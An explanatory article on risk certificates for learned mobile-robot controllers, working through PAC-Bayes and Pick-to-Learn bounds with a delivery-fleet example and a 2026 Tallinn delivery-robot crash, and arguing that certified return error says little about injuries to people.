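# Risk certificates for mobile robots that share space with people: what guarantees deployment would need

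## What is a risk certificate, and why would robots that move among people need one?

A risk certificate is a numerical limit, computed from test data and held with a stated level of confidence, on how badly a learned system will do on new cases. Researchers first developed these certificates for programs that classify images, where a mistake produces a wrong label. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) extended them to learned control of robots, where a mistake can injure someone.

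A crash in Tallinn, Estonia, illustrates what such a limit would have to cover. At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply but still hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Loštšin (2026) reported the crash for ERR, the Estonian public broadcaster, in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. The city's transport company put the number of injured at up to nine, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). By 6 November, Wilkins (2026) was reporting "at least nine" in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, so the sources disagree on whether nine is the maximum or the minimum.

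Starship Technologies developed the robot, which belonged to the delivery company Bolt (Kaper, 2026, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*). Starship blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record, a private register of robot incidents. A Chinese summary of Kaper's story, IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), adds that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly. This second-hand detail matters because a broken sensor can be repaired, whereas a scene that misleads a working sensor will mislead every robot with the same software.

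The transport company also alleges that the robot drove off before the police came, while Starship says it stood beside the road for several minutes afterwards. The robot touched none of the injured. Nobody disputes that it misread a signal, a driver reacted, and people inside a bus were injured when they fell.

### The parts of a certificate

Suppose a company runs 100 sidewalk delivery robots. Each weighs 35 kg and has a top speed of 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. A trip takes 30 minutes, and the fleet makes 2,000 trips a day.

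The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. Here the policy is a trained neural network: camera images and wheel speeds go in, and a new speed and steering angle come out, several times a second. A *run* is one complete trial of the policy from start to finish, in this case one trip from shop to door. (Papers also call it an episode or a rollout.)

Engineers often train such a policy by reinforcement learning, a method in which they assign points, called *reward*, to each step of a run and adjust the network until it collects more of them. They might give one point for every metre closer to the door and take away fifty for striking a kerb. The *return* is the sum of the points in a run, usually with later points discounted. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

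r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a point that arrives ten seconds from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. The points are the designers' choice throughout. If they forget to penalise crossing on red, crossing on red costs the policy nothing.

A *harm event* is an outcome that someone has defined in advance as injury or dangerous contact, regardless of the reward the robot receives for it. Defining it as "the robot strikes a person" would exclude all the injuries in Tallinn. The definition "anyone is injured as a result of the robot's movement" would include them, but it would lead to an argument about causes after every accident.

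The *operating conditions* are the places, people, weather and tasks that the robot will meet, treated as a probability distribution. The distribution specifies how often the robot travels in rain, passes a school at closing time, or crosses a junction with a lit advertisement behind the traffic signal.

A certificate for the delivery robot could then state, with 95% confidence, that the current policy causes a harm event on at most 1 in 10,000 trips under the specified operating conditions.

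The 95% is the *confidence level*, which describes the reliability of the procedure that produced the limit, not the share of trips that are safe. If a hundred teams each drew their own sample of test trips and computed a limit in the same way, on average no more than five would get a limit below the true rate. A team cannot tell from its own data whether its limit is too low.

The limit also applies to the average over trips, not to any particular trip or junction, so a policy could satisfy it while failing every time at one crossing that few robots use. A small rate can also add up over a fleet. At 2,000 trips a day, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a harm event every five days on average, or 73 a year.

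Unlike an ordinary test result, a certificate allows for luck. Suppose testers ran 1,000 trips and recorded two harm events. The observed rate is 0.2%, but another thousand trips might have produced five events, or none. One of the inequalities that Tasdighi and colleagues use turns those two events into an upper limit of just under 0.8% at 95% confidence. For this fleet, that limit would permit about fifteen harm events a day. The certificate would be valid but useless, which is why so much of the research is about making the limits *tight*, meaning close to the true value.

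### Why mobile robots are a natural target

The older way to vouch for a machine is to inspect its rules. An engineer can read the line of code that cuts the motors when a scanner detects an object within half a metre, and can then test it at 0.4 and 0.6 metres. A trained network contains no such line. Its behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights together, and nobody can try all its inputs: a black-and-white picture of only ten by ten pixels can take about 10³⁰ different forms. A tester might have checked the Tallinn robot at night, near a lit advertisement, and at a junction with aligned signals, and still never have tried the three at once. (Starship's explanation leaves open whether a trained network misread the light. The difficulty is the same for any system that complicated.)

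So testers have to sample, and a certificate is a disciplined way of drawing a conclusion from a sample. Tasdighi and colleagues see a particular need for certificates in reinforcement learning, because policies trained this way are very sensitive to their starting conditions and can change their behaviour drastically during training. They think physical robots seldom use such policies mainly because there is no method to quantify the risk of malfunction.

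Another reason is that pedestrians have not agreed to the risk. A warehouse worker has a contract and should have some training, but a pedestrian has neither, and the passengers on the Tallinn bus had not ordered anything. Some people object outright. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere* describes a crash in Chicago amid a protest against delivery robots, a few weeks after a local politician had refused to allow them into his district. A statistic can't replace consent, but it could give a city council a definite figure to accept or reject on its residents' behalf, instead of a company's assurance that safety comes first.

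At its full speed of 1.5 m/s, the 35 kg robot has about 39 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 35 × 1.5²), as much as a 4 kg weight that has fallen one metre. A collision might leave a healthy adult with a bruise. For an old person, the greater danger is falling after being hit.

All 100 robots in the fleet run the same policy, so they would all misjudge the same junction, whereas a human courier's misjudgment is limited to that courier. After the Tallinn crash, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated, which is the sensible response to a fault that any of them might share. A common policy also helps the tester, because a trip by any robot is evidence about all of them, as long as their hardware matches.

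The robots' trips are easier to analyze statistically than the operation of most other machines that can injure people, because they are short, have a clear beginning and end, and are numerous. The invented fleet completes 14,000 trips a week, and an analyst can record whether a harm event took place on each one.

The first limit on this convenience is that serious harm is rare. If the true rate were one harm event in a million trips, the fleet would run for an average of 500 days before the first one. Until then, the data would contain only trips without harm, and it takes a very large number of those to support a strict upper limit on the harm rate. More frequent events, such as crossing on red, are easier to count, but most of them hurt no one, so inferring an injury rate from the rate of red-light crossings needs a separate argument.

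A harder problem is that city streets keep changing. The standard theorems assume that the test runs are independent draws from one distribution and that future runs will come from the same one. In a city, that distribution changes as people put up advertisements, dig up pavements and move bus stops. Even Starship's rerouting changed the operating conditions, so trips through the junction became weaker evidence about trips that avoid it.

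People near a robot also react to it. The bus driver in Tallinn braked because of what the robot did, and test trips on an empty road would not have included such a reaction. Pedestrians who learn that a robot always gives way may start to walk straight at it.

A certificate still has value despite these limits, but that value depends heavily on its stated operating conditions. For a public street, those conditions are the hardest part to describe honestly.

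### Four kinds of robot

The difficulty depends on the robot. Delivery robots have the least control over whom they meet. According to Сител's *Естонија*, a Macedonian version of a news agency story on the crash, Starship's robots can carry up to 15 kg over 5 km, and in Estonia they travel the pavements fully autonomously. They are light and move at about walking pace, but anyone may be in the way: a toddler, a cyclist, a blind person with a cane, a dog on a long lead.

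Many warehouse vehicles move no faster than a delivery robot but weigh far more. A vehicle that weighs 500 kg with its load and moves at 1.5 m/s carries about 560 joules, some fourteen times as much as a 35 kg delivery robot at the same speed. But the people around it are adults who know it is there, and its owner decides on the lighting, the floor markings and who may come in. Its operating conditions are therefore easier to specify than a delivery robot's, and a certificate for them is more believable.

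Home and care robots are mostly slow, and range from vacuum cleaners of a few kilograms to machines of several tens of kilograms. They meet the same few people every day, and those people may be frail, asleep or crawling on the floor. Certifying these robots is difficult because homes vary. A certificate based on a sample of a thousand homes limits the average risk across homes of that kind, but the risk in a particular home, such as one with steep stairs, may be higher.

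A humanoid robot can weigh as much as a person, and it can fall on someone, a hazard that a low, wheeled machine hardly has. If a 60 kg humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, even if the robot was standing still. Its makers may also intend it for both factories and homes, so there may be no single population of bystanders to describe.

### Incidents without trip counts

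For delivery robots, the public evidence from 2026 consists largely of separate cases rather than the injury rates one would like to start from. Besides the Tallinn crash, there is a lawsuit in Arizona, where a 73-year-old woman alleges, as Wilkins reports, that a Starship robot pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) mentions a New Jersey man who says that a robot struck him on his bicycle and that he plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company. Robots have also smashed the glass of bus shelters in Chicago and Valence, with no reported injuries, according to *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor. An earlier collision between a robot and a bus in Tallinn, in April 2020, hurt no one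 either.

These cases are not a full count of injuries in 2026, and they can't be used to estimate the total for 2025. Newspapers report crashes caught on camera and lawsuits with sympathetic plaintiffs, but they seldom hear about minor injuries such as a bruised shin. Even the register's entry on Tallinn is based only on press reports, with no document from a regulator or a court.

The accounts also lack the other half of a rate, the *exposure*, which is how many trips the robots made or how many hours they spent among people. The closest figure is Starship's own count of more than ten million completed deliveries, which IT之家 takes from the company's website. Dividing the known injuries by ten million would be meaningless, because the ten million is a running total for the whole company and no tally of injuries over those same deliveries accompanies it. A rate needs both numbers from the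 same robots over the same period. Without them, nobody can say whether the Tallinn crash was a freak event or roughly what one should expect from that many trips. A good record for delivery robots also wouldn't show that warehouse vehicles, home robots or humanoids are safe, and each of those would need its own injury and exposure figures.

Operators can count their own trips, so a certificate based on their logs is at least conceivable, but the research has not yet produced one. Tasdighi and colleagues cite physical harm as a motive, warning that robots are likely to cause it when they perform differently in use than they did in validation. They suggest in a single sentence that certificates would be of particular interest for mobile platforms, which interact with their surroundings and with people. Their experiments, however, used only simulated walking robots and involved no people. They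 put an upper limit on the *return error*, the squared gap between the return predicted for a policy and the return it collects. For the delivery robot, that would limit how far the points forecast for a trip could be from the points earned. Injuries would affect this error only to the extent that the designers had assigned them a penalty in points.

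## How is a certificate on return error computed?

Limiting the return error requires a prediction of the return, which is the reward the policy will collect. Tasdighi and colleagues therefore pair the policy with a second network that makes this prediction. Their limit applies to the second network's error, so a policy that makes the robot fall every time could still get an excellent certificate if the network accurately predicts the resulting return.

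### From a trained policy to a number

The first step is to train the policy and then freeze it. Training uses an *actor-critic* method, in which one network (the actor) chooses the movements, another (the critic) estimates the return still to come, and the actor learns from the critic's estimates. For the delivery company, the frozen policy would be one software release. If an engineer adjusts the weights afterwards, the result is a new policy that the certificate does not cover.

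The robot then makes a set of fresh runs under the frozen policy. Each data point pairs a state the robot passed through with the discounted return it collected from there to the end of the run, so one run yields many data points. At ten steps a second, a 30-minute delivery trip passes through 18,000 states.

In the third step, the researchers fit the network that predicts return from state. The network is *probabilistic*, meaning each weight has an average value and a spread instead of one fixed number. It draws new weights at random when it makes a prediction, so the researchers are fitting a population of slightly different predictors.

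Last, the researchers compute the population's average squared error on the recorded data and raise it by a margin to get the certificate. The margin has to allow for the chance that the recorded runs were unusually easy to predict, and for the researchers having chosen their predictors using those same runs.

### What PAC-Bayes adds to a test

The second of these is harder to allow for. If a thousand people each guess the outcome of ten coin tosses, on average about one of them gets all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the eleventh. Similarly, when someone selects a network from an enormous range of possible networks because it fits the recorded trips, the fit may be due to chance and may not carry over to new trips.

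*PAC-Bayes* theory quantifies that suspicion. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and Bayes refers to the theory's two probability distributions over predictors. The analyst fixes the *prior*, P, before seeing the data and chooses the *posterior*, Q, afterwards. Unlike in Bayesian statistics, the prior need not express a belief and the posterior need not follow from Bayes' rule. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* that the guarantee holds for any prior that does not depend on the data, and for every posterior at once. A bad prior therefore makes the limit too loose to be useful but does not invalidate it.

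What the analyst pays for is the distance from P to Q, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL for short:

KL(Q‖P) = the sum, over all predictors h, of Q(h) · ln(Q(h)/P(h))

Suppose there are only four predictors and the prior gives each a probability of 1/4. If the data leave the posterior equal to the prior, the divergence is zero. If the posterior puts half its probability on each of two predictors, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69, and if it puts everything on one, the divergence is ln 4, about 1.39. For a probabilistic network whose weights have bell-shaped distributions, moving the average of one weight by one standard deviation, with the spread unchanged, adds 0.5 to the divergence. Moving ten weights this way adds 5, and so does moving a thousand weights by a tenth of a standard deviation each. Networks often have far more than a thousand weights.

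The central result is the *PAC-Bayes-kl inequality*. Write L̂ for the average loss on n recorded data points and L for the average loss on new ones, both averaged over predictors drawn from Q. The losses must lie between 0 and 1, so an analyst may first have to cap and rescale them. If the data points are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(L̂‖L) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

The small kl on the left is the same divergence for two yes-or-no probabilities:

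kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero when q and p are equal and grows as they move apart. The inequality therefore limits how far the true loss can be from the observed one. This limit shrinks with more data and grows as the predictors are tailored more.

The true loss L appears inside a logarithm on the left, and no simple formula solves for it. A computer finds the limit by *inversion*. It starts at the observed loss and tries increasing values of p until kl(L̂‖p) reaches the right-hand side.

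For the delivery robot, an analyst might have 1,000 independent data points, an average loss of 0.10, a divergence of 5 and a δ of 0.05. Then ln(2√1000/0.05) is 7.14, so the right-hand side is (5 + 7.14)/1000, or 0.0121. At p = 0.15 the kl is 0.0109, which is too small, and at p = 0.16 it is 0.0151, which is too large. The two sides are equal at about 0.153, so the analyst can state with 95% confidence that the average loss on new data is at most 0.153.

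The same calculation with other inputs shows what drives the answer:

| Independent data points | KL(Q‖P) | Limit, if the observed loss is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.140 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.153 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.230 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.293 |

A simpler way to deal with the selection problem is to fit the predictor on half of the data and test it on the other half. The limit then has no divergence term, because the test half played no part in choosing the predictor. With 500 test points, the same loss of 0.10 and a simpler form of the inequality, the limit is 0.136, which is better than the 0.153 in the example. PAC-Bayes is the better choice only if a predictor fitted on half the data is noticeably worse, or if the divergence is very small. The first condition may well hold when the data come from a few hundred costly runs on real hardware. There is little reason to expect it to hold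 when a simulator can produce runs at almost no cost.

A smaller correction is needed because analysts cannot average over the infinite population of networks. They sample a finite number and apply the kl inequality a second time to account for the sampling error. If 1,000 sampled networks have an average loss of 0.10 on the recorded data, the average over the whole population could be as high as 0.131, at 99% confidence. With 10,000 networks that figure drops to 0.109, so reducing this part of the margin takes only more computing time.

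### Starting closer, and starting over

The table suggests putting the prior close to where the posterior will end up. To do this, the analyst can build a *data-informed prior* from one portion of the runs and compute the limit on the rest. This reduces the divergence, often by a great deal, but it also reduces n, because the runs used for the prior can't also be used to compute the limit. Wu and colleagues trace the idea to 2007 and note that the smaller divergence doesn't always make up for the smaller n.

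A further refinement splits the loss of the final predictors into two parts and limits each separately. The first part is the *excess loss*, which is how much worse they do than a reference predictor h* obtained from the first portion of the data. The second is the loss of h* itself. If the final predictors and h* do badly on the same difficult states, the excess loss is close to zero on nearly every data point, so it varies little and its limit needs only a small margin. The excess loss can be negative, so limiting it requires a more elaborate inequality than the one above. Because h* is a single predictor fixed in advance, the limit on its loss has no divergence term.

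Wu and colleagues wanted to repeat the trick many times without throwing away evidence at each stage. Their solution is to split the data into portions and build a chain of distributions, each of which serves as the prior for the next. The limit at step t is

B_t = E_t + κ_t · B_(t−1)

Here B_(t−1) is the bound from the previous step, κ_t is a discount that the analyst sets in advance, usually to 1/2, and E_t is an upper bound on the new predictors' loss minus κ_t times the old predictors' loss. The first bound, B_1, is an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound with a prior that does not depend on the data.

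The chain saves evidence because the old predictors depend only on early portions of the data, so every later portion can still be used to test them. Tasdighi and colleagues divide 100 runs into six portions of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50. The first distribution is learned from 3 runs, but its limit uses all 100. The limit for the fifth uses 75 runs, and the limit for the last uses 50. The portions grow because a few runs are enough to find roughly the right region, while fine adjustments need more.

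With κ at 1/2, six steps unroll to

B_6 = E_6 + E_5/2 + E_4/4 + E_3/8 + E_2/16 + B_1/32

so a dreadful first limit hardly matters by the end. Wu and colleagues show this at work on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training image classifiers. Their first limit on the error rate was 0.612. At the second step E was 0.114, and adding half of 0.612 gave 0.42. By the eighth step, the limit had come down to 0.158, with an actual test error of 0.097.

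That is a large improvement on a simple data-informed prior, which gave a limit of 0.408 on the same images. The recursive method gave a lower limit because it trained a much better classifier. The gap between limit and test error was wider, at 0.061, compared with 0.037 for the simple method, whose classifier had a test error of 0.371.

Recursion has to deliver better predictors to do clearly better than the simple method. Suppose the predictors have stopped improving and the true loss is 0.10 at every step. The excess over half the old loss is then 0.05. If each bound E on that excess includes a margin of 0.03, then E is 0.08, and the bound B on the loss settles where B = 0.08 + B/2, which is 0.16. The final margin is 0.06, twice the margin of a single step. Without further improvement in the predictors, recursion can therefore beat the simple method only if the margin on the excess loss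 is less than half as wide as the margin on the plain loss. When old and new predictors fail on exactly the same cases, the excess loss is half the plain loss on each case, so its margin is about half as wide and the two methods roughly tie.

### What the simulated robots showed

Tasdighi and colleagues tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is a standard testing ground for learned control. They used five simulated bodies, among them the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Humanoid, and trained policies with REDQ, an actor-critic method that relies on a group of critics instead of one or two. They froze policies at three stages of training, from early to expert, which made 75 policies in all. For each policy they collected 100 validation runs, from which they computed the limits, and another 100 test runs, on which they measured the error that the limits were supposed to contain.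 (These are the results of May 2025. The current abstract mentions several actor-critic methods.)

The certificates use a δ of 0.025 and allow a further 0.01 for the sampling of networks, so each holds with at least 96.5% confidence. On average, two or three of the 75 could be wrong even if the method has no flaw.

For the expert Humanoid policies, six-step recursion gave limits between 0.163 and 0.288, while the errors on the test runs were between 0.067 and 0.107. The limits are all above the errors but of the same order. That is tight by the standards of the field, since many earlier limits for neural networks were so loose that they ruled out nothing. The figures are squared gaps in return, so 0.163 doesn't mean that the forecast fails 16% of the time.

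The results are much less consistent elsewhere. One early Hopper policy got a limit of 2.850, more than eighteen times its test error of 0.155. An operator who saw only the certificate would conclude that the policy was very unpredictable, even though its test error was not much higher than those of the expert Humanoid policies. The limit is valid but uninformative, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a valid limit will be close to the test error.

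Tasdighi and colleagues credit recursion with making the limits tight, but their own tables support this less than one would expect. The simple data-informed limit, which doesn't use recursion, is lower than the recursive limit for every expert Humanoid policy. Across all 75 policies, it is lower than the six-step limit for 55.

This fits the arithmetic above. A hundred runs of one frozen policy may be enough for the simple method to find a good predictor of the return, which leaves recursion little to improve. Recursion still adds six margins and divides δ among six steps. On 60,000 images, with a classifier that kept getting better, the effect of both was negligible. It is hard to tell whether this is the whole explanation, but computing both limits is worthwhile either way. An analyst who wants to report the lower limit should give each half of δ, which adds only ln 2, or 0.69, to the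 numerator of the inequality. Most of the benefit of these certificates appears to come from the well-placed prior, which is an older and simpler idea than recursion.

The tables also have a column headed "Last Portion", which the paper never defines. It most likely gives an ordinary PAC-Bayes limit computed from the last portion alone, with the preceding distribution as the prior, which would make it another way of leaving out the recursion. With two-step recursion, its values are mostly close to those of the simple data-informed limit. The full limit is E_T, the contribution of the final step, plus half of the previous limit, which is never negative. The column sometimes exceeds the full limit, so it can't be E_T.

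### How many data points are there in a hundred runs?

All the limits so far rely on an inequality that requires n independent data points. The data from walking robots do not meet this requirement, because they are states from within runs, and two states from the same run have much in common.

The return from step 100 of a run consists of three rewards plus γ³ times the return from step 103. With γ = 0.99, a usual choice, γ³ is 0.97, so the two returns are nearly the same. The robot's posture is also nearly the same at both steps, so the network makes nearly the same forecast with nearly the same error, and the second error does not count as new evidence.

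Tasdighi and colleagues respond by *thinning*, which means keeping only every third or fifth state. This reduces n, which widens the margin and so moves the limit in the right direction. But even with every fifth state, the share of one return that carries over into the next is γ⁵, or 0.95. That share falls below 5% only when the states are about 300 steps apart, and runs in these simulators usually last at most 1,000 steps. If every run lasted 1,000 steps, keeping every fifth state would leave 20,000 data points from 100 runs.

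Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Their standard correction divides the number of data points by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of points in each group and c is the correlation between two points in the same group. If each run contributes 200 states and the correlation is only 0.1, the 20,000 points give an estimate of the average about as precise as 957 independent points would. If the correlation is 0.5, the equivalent number is about 199.

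In the delivery example, the table's limit of 0.153 holds if the 1,000 data points came from 1,000 separate trips. If they were ten nearly identical states from each of 100 trips, the limit should be closer to 0.293, the value in another row of the table. The observed average of 0.10 is correct in both cases, but in the second case the stated confidence in the 0.153 limit is wrong.

The Humanoid limits may still hold, since the test errors lay well below them. But this is an empirical check on a simulator that can produce another hundred runs in an afternoon. A certificate is supposed to make that check unnecessary, and without independence its "96.5%" no longer follows from the theorem.

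One repair is to average the error over each run and treat that average as a single data point. The runs are independent, provided that each starts from a fresh random state, and the kl inequality holds for any values between 0 and 1. The theorem then applies unchanged with n = 100, but the limit gets wider. If the prior also uses half of the runs, n is only 50.

Another approach is to build the dependence into the theorem. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, first posted in 2025, derive a limit that contains the *mixing time* τ, which is roughly the number of steps a robot takes to forget where it started. After that many steps, an observer could hardly tell from its state how the run began. For N long runs whose rewards per step lie between 0 and R, their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the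 true average return is no lower than the observed average minus

√( R² · τ · [KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)] / (N · (1 − γ²)) )

P and Q are distributions over policies here because there is no separate predictor. The bound in effect divides the number of runs by τ, so a process whose past affects it for a hundred times as long needs a hundred times as many runs for the same margin. For example, if N = 100, the divergence is 5, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100R. The margin is then about 2% of that maximum for τ = 1, 20% for τ = 100 and 65% for τ = 1,000.

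The result improves on earlier theorems of this kind, which became useless at such values of γ. Zitouni and colleagues also computed their limit repeatedly during training on four MuJoCo bodies, and it tightened as the policies improved. But the simple repair, which treats each run's return as one data point between 0 and 100R and uses no mixing time, gives a margin of at most 23% for the same inputs. The new theorem gives a smaller margin only if τ is below about 130 steps.

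τ is also unknown for a complicated robot. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards decays, check the estimate against features of the robot's state, and keep the largest value seen so far. They note that an overestimate only loosens the bound, but an underestimate makes it overconfident, and δ doesn't cover that possibility. For example, a delivery robot's wheel speeds stop depending on earlier speeds within seconds, but rain, school holidays or a scratched camera lens can last for the whole trip, and an estimate based on rewards might miss them. The theorem gives a lower bound on the return, whereas Tasdighi and colleagues give an upper bound on forecast error, so it can't directly correct the Humanoid figures.

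### Picking the hard cases

Some of these complications come from PAC-Bayes. In *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) point out that PAC-Bayes normally certifies a random draw from a distribution, which is awkward for an engineer who wants to certify one design. They add that getting a good prior often uses up data. Their alternative certifies a single design and uses all the data for both design and certification.

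Pick-to-Learn runs the engineer's existing training method in a loop. The engineer first chooses a property that each data point either satisfies or violates. For the return predictor of a frozen delivery policy, the property could be that the predicted return for a trip is within 20 points of the actual return. The loop trains the predictor on a small subset of the trips, finds the remaining trip with the largest prediction error, adds it to the subset and trains again. In its basic form, the loop stops when every trip outside the subset satisfies the property.

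The fewer trips the loop picks, the stronger the guarantee. Suppose it stopped after picking 10 out of 1,000, and the predictor had no failures on the other 990. If the ten trips had been fixed in advance, a predictor with a true failure rate of ε would have achieved this with probability (1 − ε)⁹⁹⁰. Because they weren't, the analyst multiplies this probability by the number of ways to choose ten trips out of 1,000, about 2.6 × 10²³, and by another 1,000 because the number ten wasn't fixed in advance either. Setting the product equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a failure rate of at most 6.2%, with 95% confidence.

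Paccagnan and colleagues rely on a newer theorem that gives tighter limits than this crude argument. It uses the fact that the loop would pick the same ten trips again if someone deleted some of the others, so most of those 2.6 × 10²³ combinations could never have come up. In experiments on several standard control problems, they report that their designs and certificates often outperform those from the usual methods.

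Pick-to-Learn still requires independent data points, but this assumption is easier to satisfy because the natural data point is a whole trip rather than a state within one. The limit is also easier to interpret than an average squared error, because it applies to the share of future trips on which the forecast will miss by more than 20 points.

In principle, the loop could train the policy itself and certify some property of its driving, which would be closer to what a city council wants to know. This requires data that don't depend on what the policy does. Paccagnan and colleagues have in mind data such as recorded disturbances. A recorded gust of wind, for example, can be replayed against any new controller. Recordings of pedestrians don't meet the requirement, because the pedestrians were reacting to the controller in use at the time.

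## What does a small return error say about harm to people?

A small return error means an analyst can accurately predict the robot's total reward, but that reward may be low and may have nothing to do with injuries.

A policy that harms people can have a much smaller return error than one that never touches anyone. Two invented policies for the delivery robot, on trips of one kilometre, show how. Under the first, the robot bumps into somebody on every trip. It earns 1,000 points for the distance and loses 50 for the contact, so a network that always predicts 950 has a return error of zero. Under the second, the robot never touches anyone, but on half of its trips it meets a blocked pavement that it could not foresee and gives up after 600 metres, earning 600 points. The best forecast is then 800 points, which is wrong by 200 every time, so the average squared error is 40,000.

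A short piece of algebra gives the reason. Write G for the return, f(s) for the forecast from state s, and E[G|s] for the average return from that state. Then

E[(f(s) − G)²] = E[(f(s) − E[G|s])²] + E[Var(G|s)]

The first term on the right is the distance between the forecast and the best possible forecast. The second is how much the return still varies once the state is known. A certificate limits the sum of the two, which does not depend on the size of the average return.

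The tables of Tasdighi and colleagues may contain a real case. One Hopper policy, a third of the way through its training, had a test error of 0.004, while the five fully trained Hopper policies had errors between 0.041 and 0.061. The tables don't list the returns, so the policy may have hopped unusually steadily, but it more probably fell over early in every run. If a policy collects almost no reward, a sensible forecast of its return can't be far off. The certified limit on its error was a loose 1.629, which nobody would have taken as a sign of a good policy, but with enough runs the limit would fall towards 0.004.

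### From points to injuries

A robot that computes its reward from its own camera and wheel data can't detect injuries like those of the bus passengers in Tallinn, so they don't lower its reward. To include them, someone would have to review the trips afterwards and mark the ones that hurt people.

Even when designers account for a harm, they have to decide how large the penalty for it should be. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to squat without letting its body drop too low. A standard algorithm with a penalty for dropping too low did about as well as their more elaborate method if they chose the penalty's weight well. They found that the right weight depends heavily on the task, and they know of no clear way to choose it in advance.

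Discounting gives little weight to what happens later in a trip. Tasdighi and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, and 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is 0.0066, so a point that arrives 500 steps from now keeps less than 1% of its weight. Those 500 steps take 25 seconds for a robot that makes twenty decisions a second and 50 seconds for the delivery robot, which makes ten. A forecast at the shop door therefore covers roughly the first minute of a 30-minute trip. A collision in minute twenty still enters the data, because the certificate averages over states from the whole run, including those just before the collision. Tasdighi and colleagues defend the discount by arguing that near-term risks matter more for decisions, while distant ones depend on outside factors that nobody can account for. They add that an analyst could compute a valid limit for undiscounted returns. That seems the better choice for a delivery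 company, since an injury in minute twenty is as bad as one in minute one.

Rare disasters barely change the average return error. Suppose the designers deduct 500 points for striking a person, ten times the penalty for a kerb, and the robot strikes somebody without warning on one trip in 1,000, which for this fleet means two people a day. Suppose also that in ordinary driving the forecast misses by about 3 points, for an average squared error of 9. Each collision lowers the returns from all the states that led to it by the discounted 500 points, which the forecast did not foresee. The squares of those errors add up to 500²/(1 − 0.99²), or about 12.6 million. But a thousand trips contain 18 million states, so the average squared error rises by only 0.7, from 9 to 9.7, about as much as a week of rain might add. If the analyst caps each squared error at 100 so that the PAC-Bayes inequality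 applies, the rise shrinks to about 0.002.

The published scores have no physical unit either. Tasdighi and colleagues divide each squared error by the largest return they observed for that simulated body. If that return were 100 points, a score of 0.163 would stand for a squared error of 16.3 and a typical miss of about 4 points. If they had divided by the square of the largest return, the same score would mean a typical miss of about 40 points. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designers doubled every reward, the squared errors would quadruple and the largest return would double, so the score would double even though the robot moved as before. Even after converting a score back to points, a reader could not compare it with a force on a person's shin, because the points combine metres travelled and kerbs struck.

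### What an error of 0.01 permits

These problems are easier to see in an example that favors return error. Suppose the analyst scales the return so that the worst possible trip scores 0 and the best scores 1, and a certificate limits the average squared gap between forecast and return to 0.01. The root-mean-square error is then at most 0.1, which sounds harmless.

*Markov's inequality* uses the average to limit how often large misses can occur. For any quantity X that is never negative, the probability that X is at least a is no more than the average of X divided by a. A shortfall of 0.5 has a square of 0.25, so the probability of a shortfall at least that large is at most 0.01/0.25, or 4%. For a fleet that makes 2,000 trips a day, the certificate would allow 80 trips a day on which the return falls short of the forecast by at least half the scale. A drop from a forecast of 1 to a return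 of 0 could occur on 1% of trips, or 20 a day.

The true numbers may be far lower, but the certificate does not rule these out. If the forecast were perfect on 96% of trips and 0.5 too high on the rest, the average squared error would be 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01.

The 4% can be read as a share of trips only under several assumptions. Each trip has to contribute one forecast, made at the start, and one return, and all trips have to count equally. The certificates of Tasdighi and colleagues average over states instead. Since 4% of a trip's 18,000 states is 720 states, such a limit would allow the forecast to be badly wrong for 72 seconds of every trip. The return also has to cover the whole trip, which rules out a discount factor of 0.99. Finally, future trips have to be independent draws from the same operating conditions as the test trips, but wear, shifting loads and encounters with people change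 a robot's data over time, as Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*.

Even granting all that, the count of 80 large shortfalls doesn't measure how many people are hurt. A robot can lose half its points because of a locked gate without hurting anyone. A collision with a penalty of 50 points out of 1,000 lowers the score by only 0.05, and a collision that the network predicts produces no shortfall.

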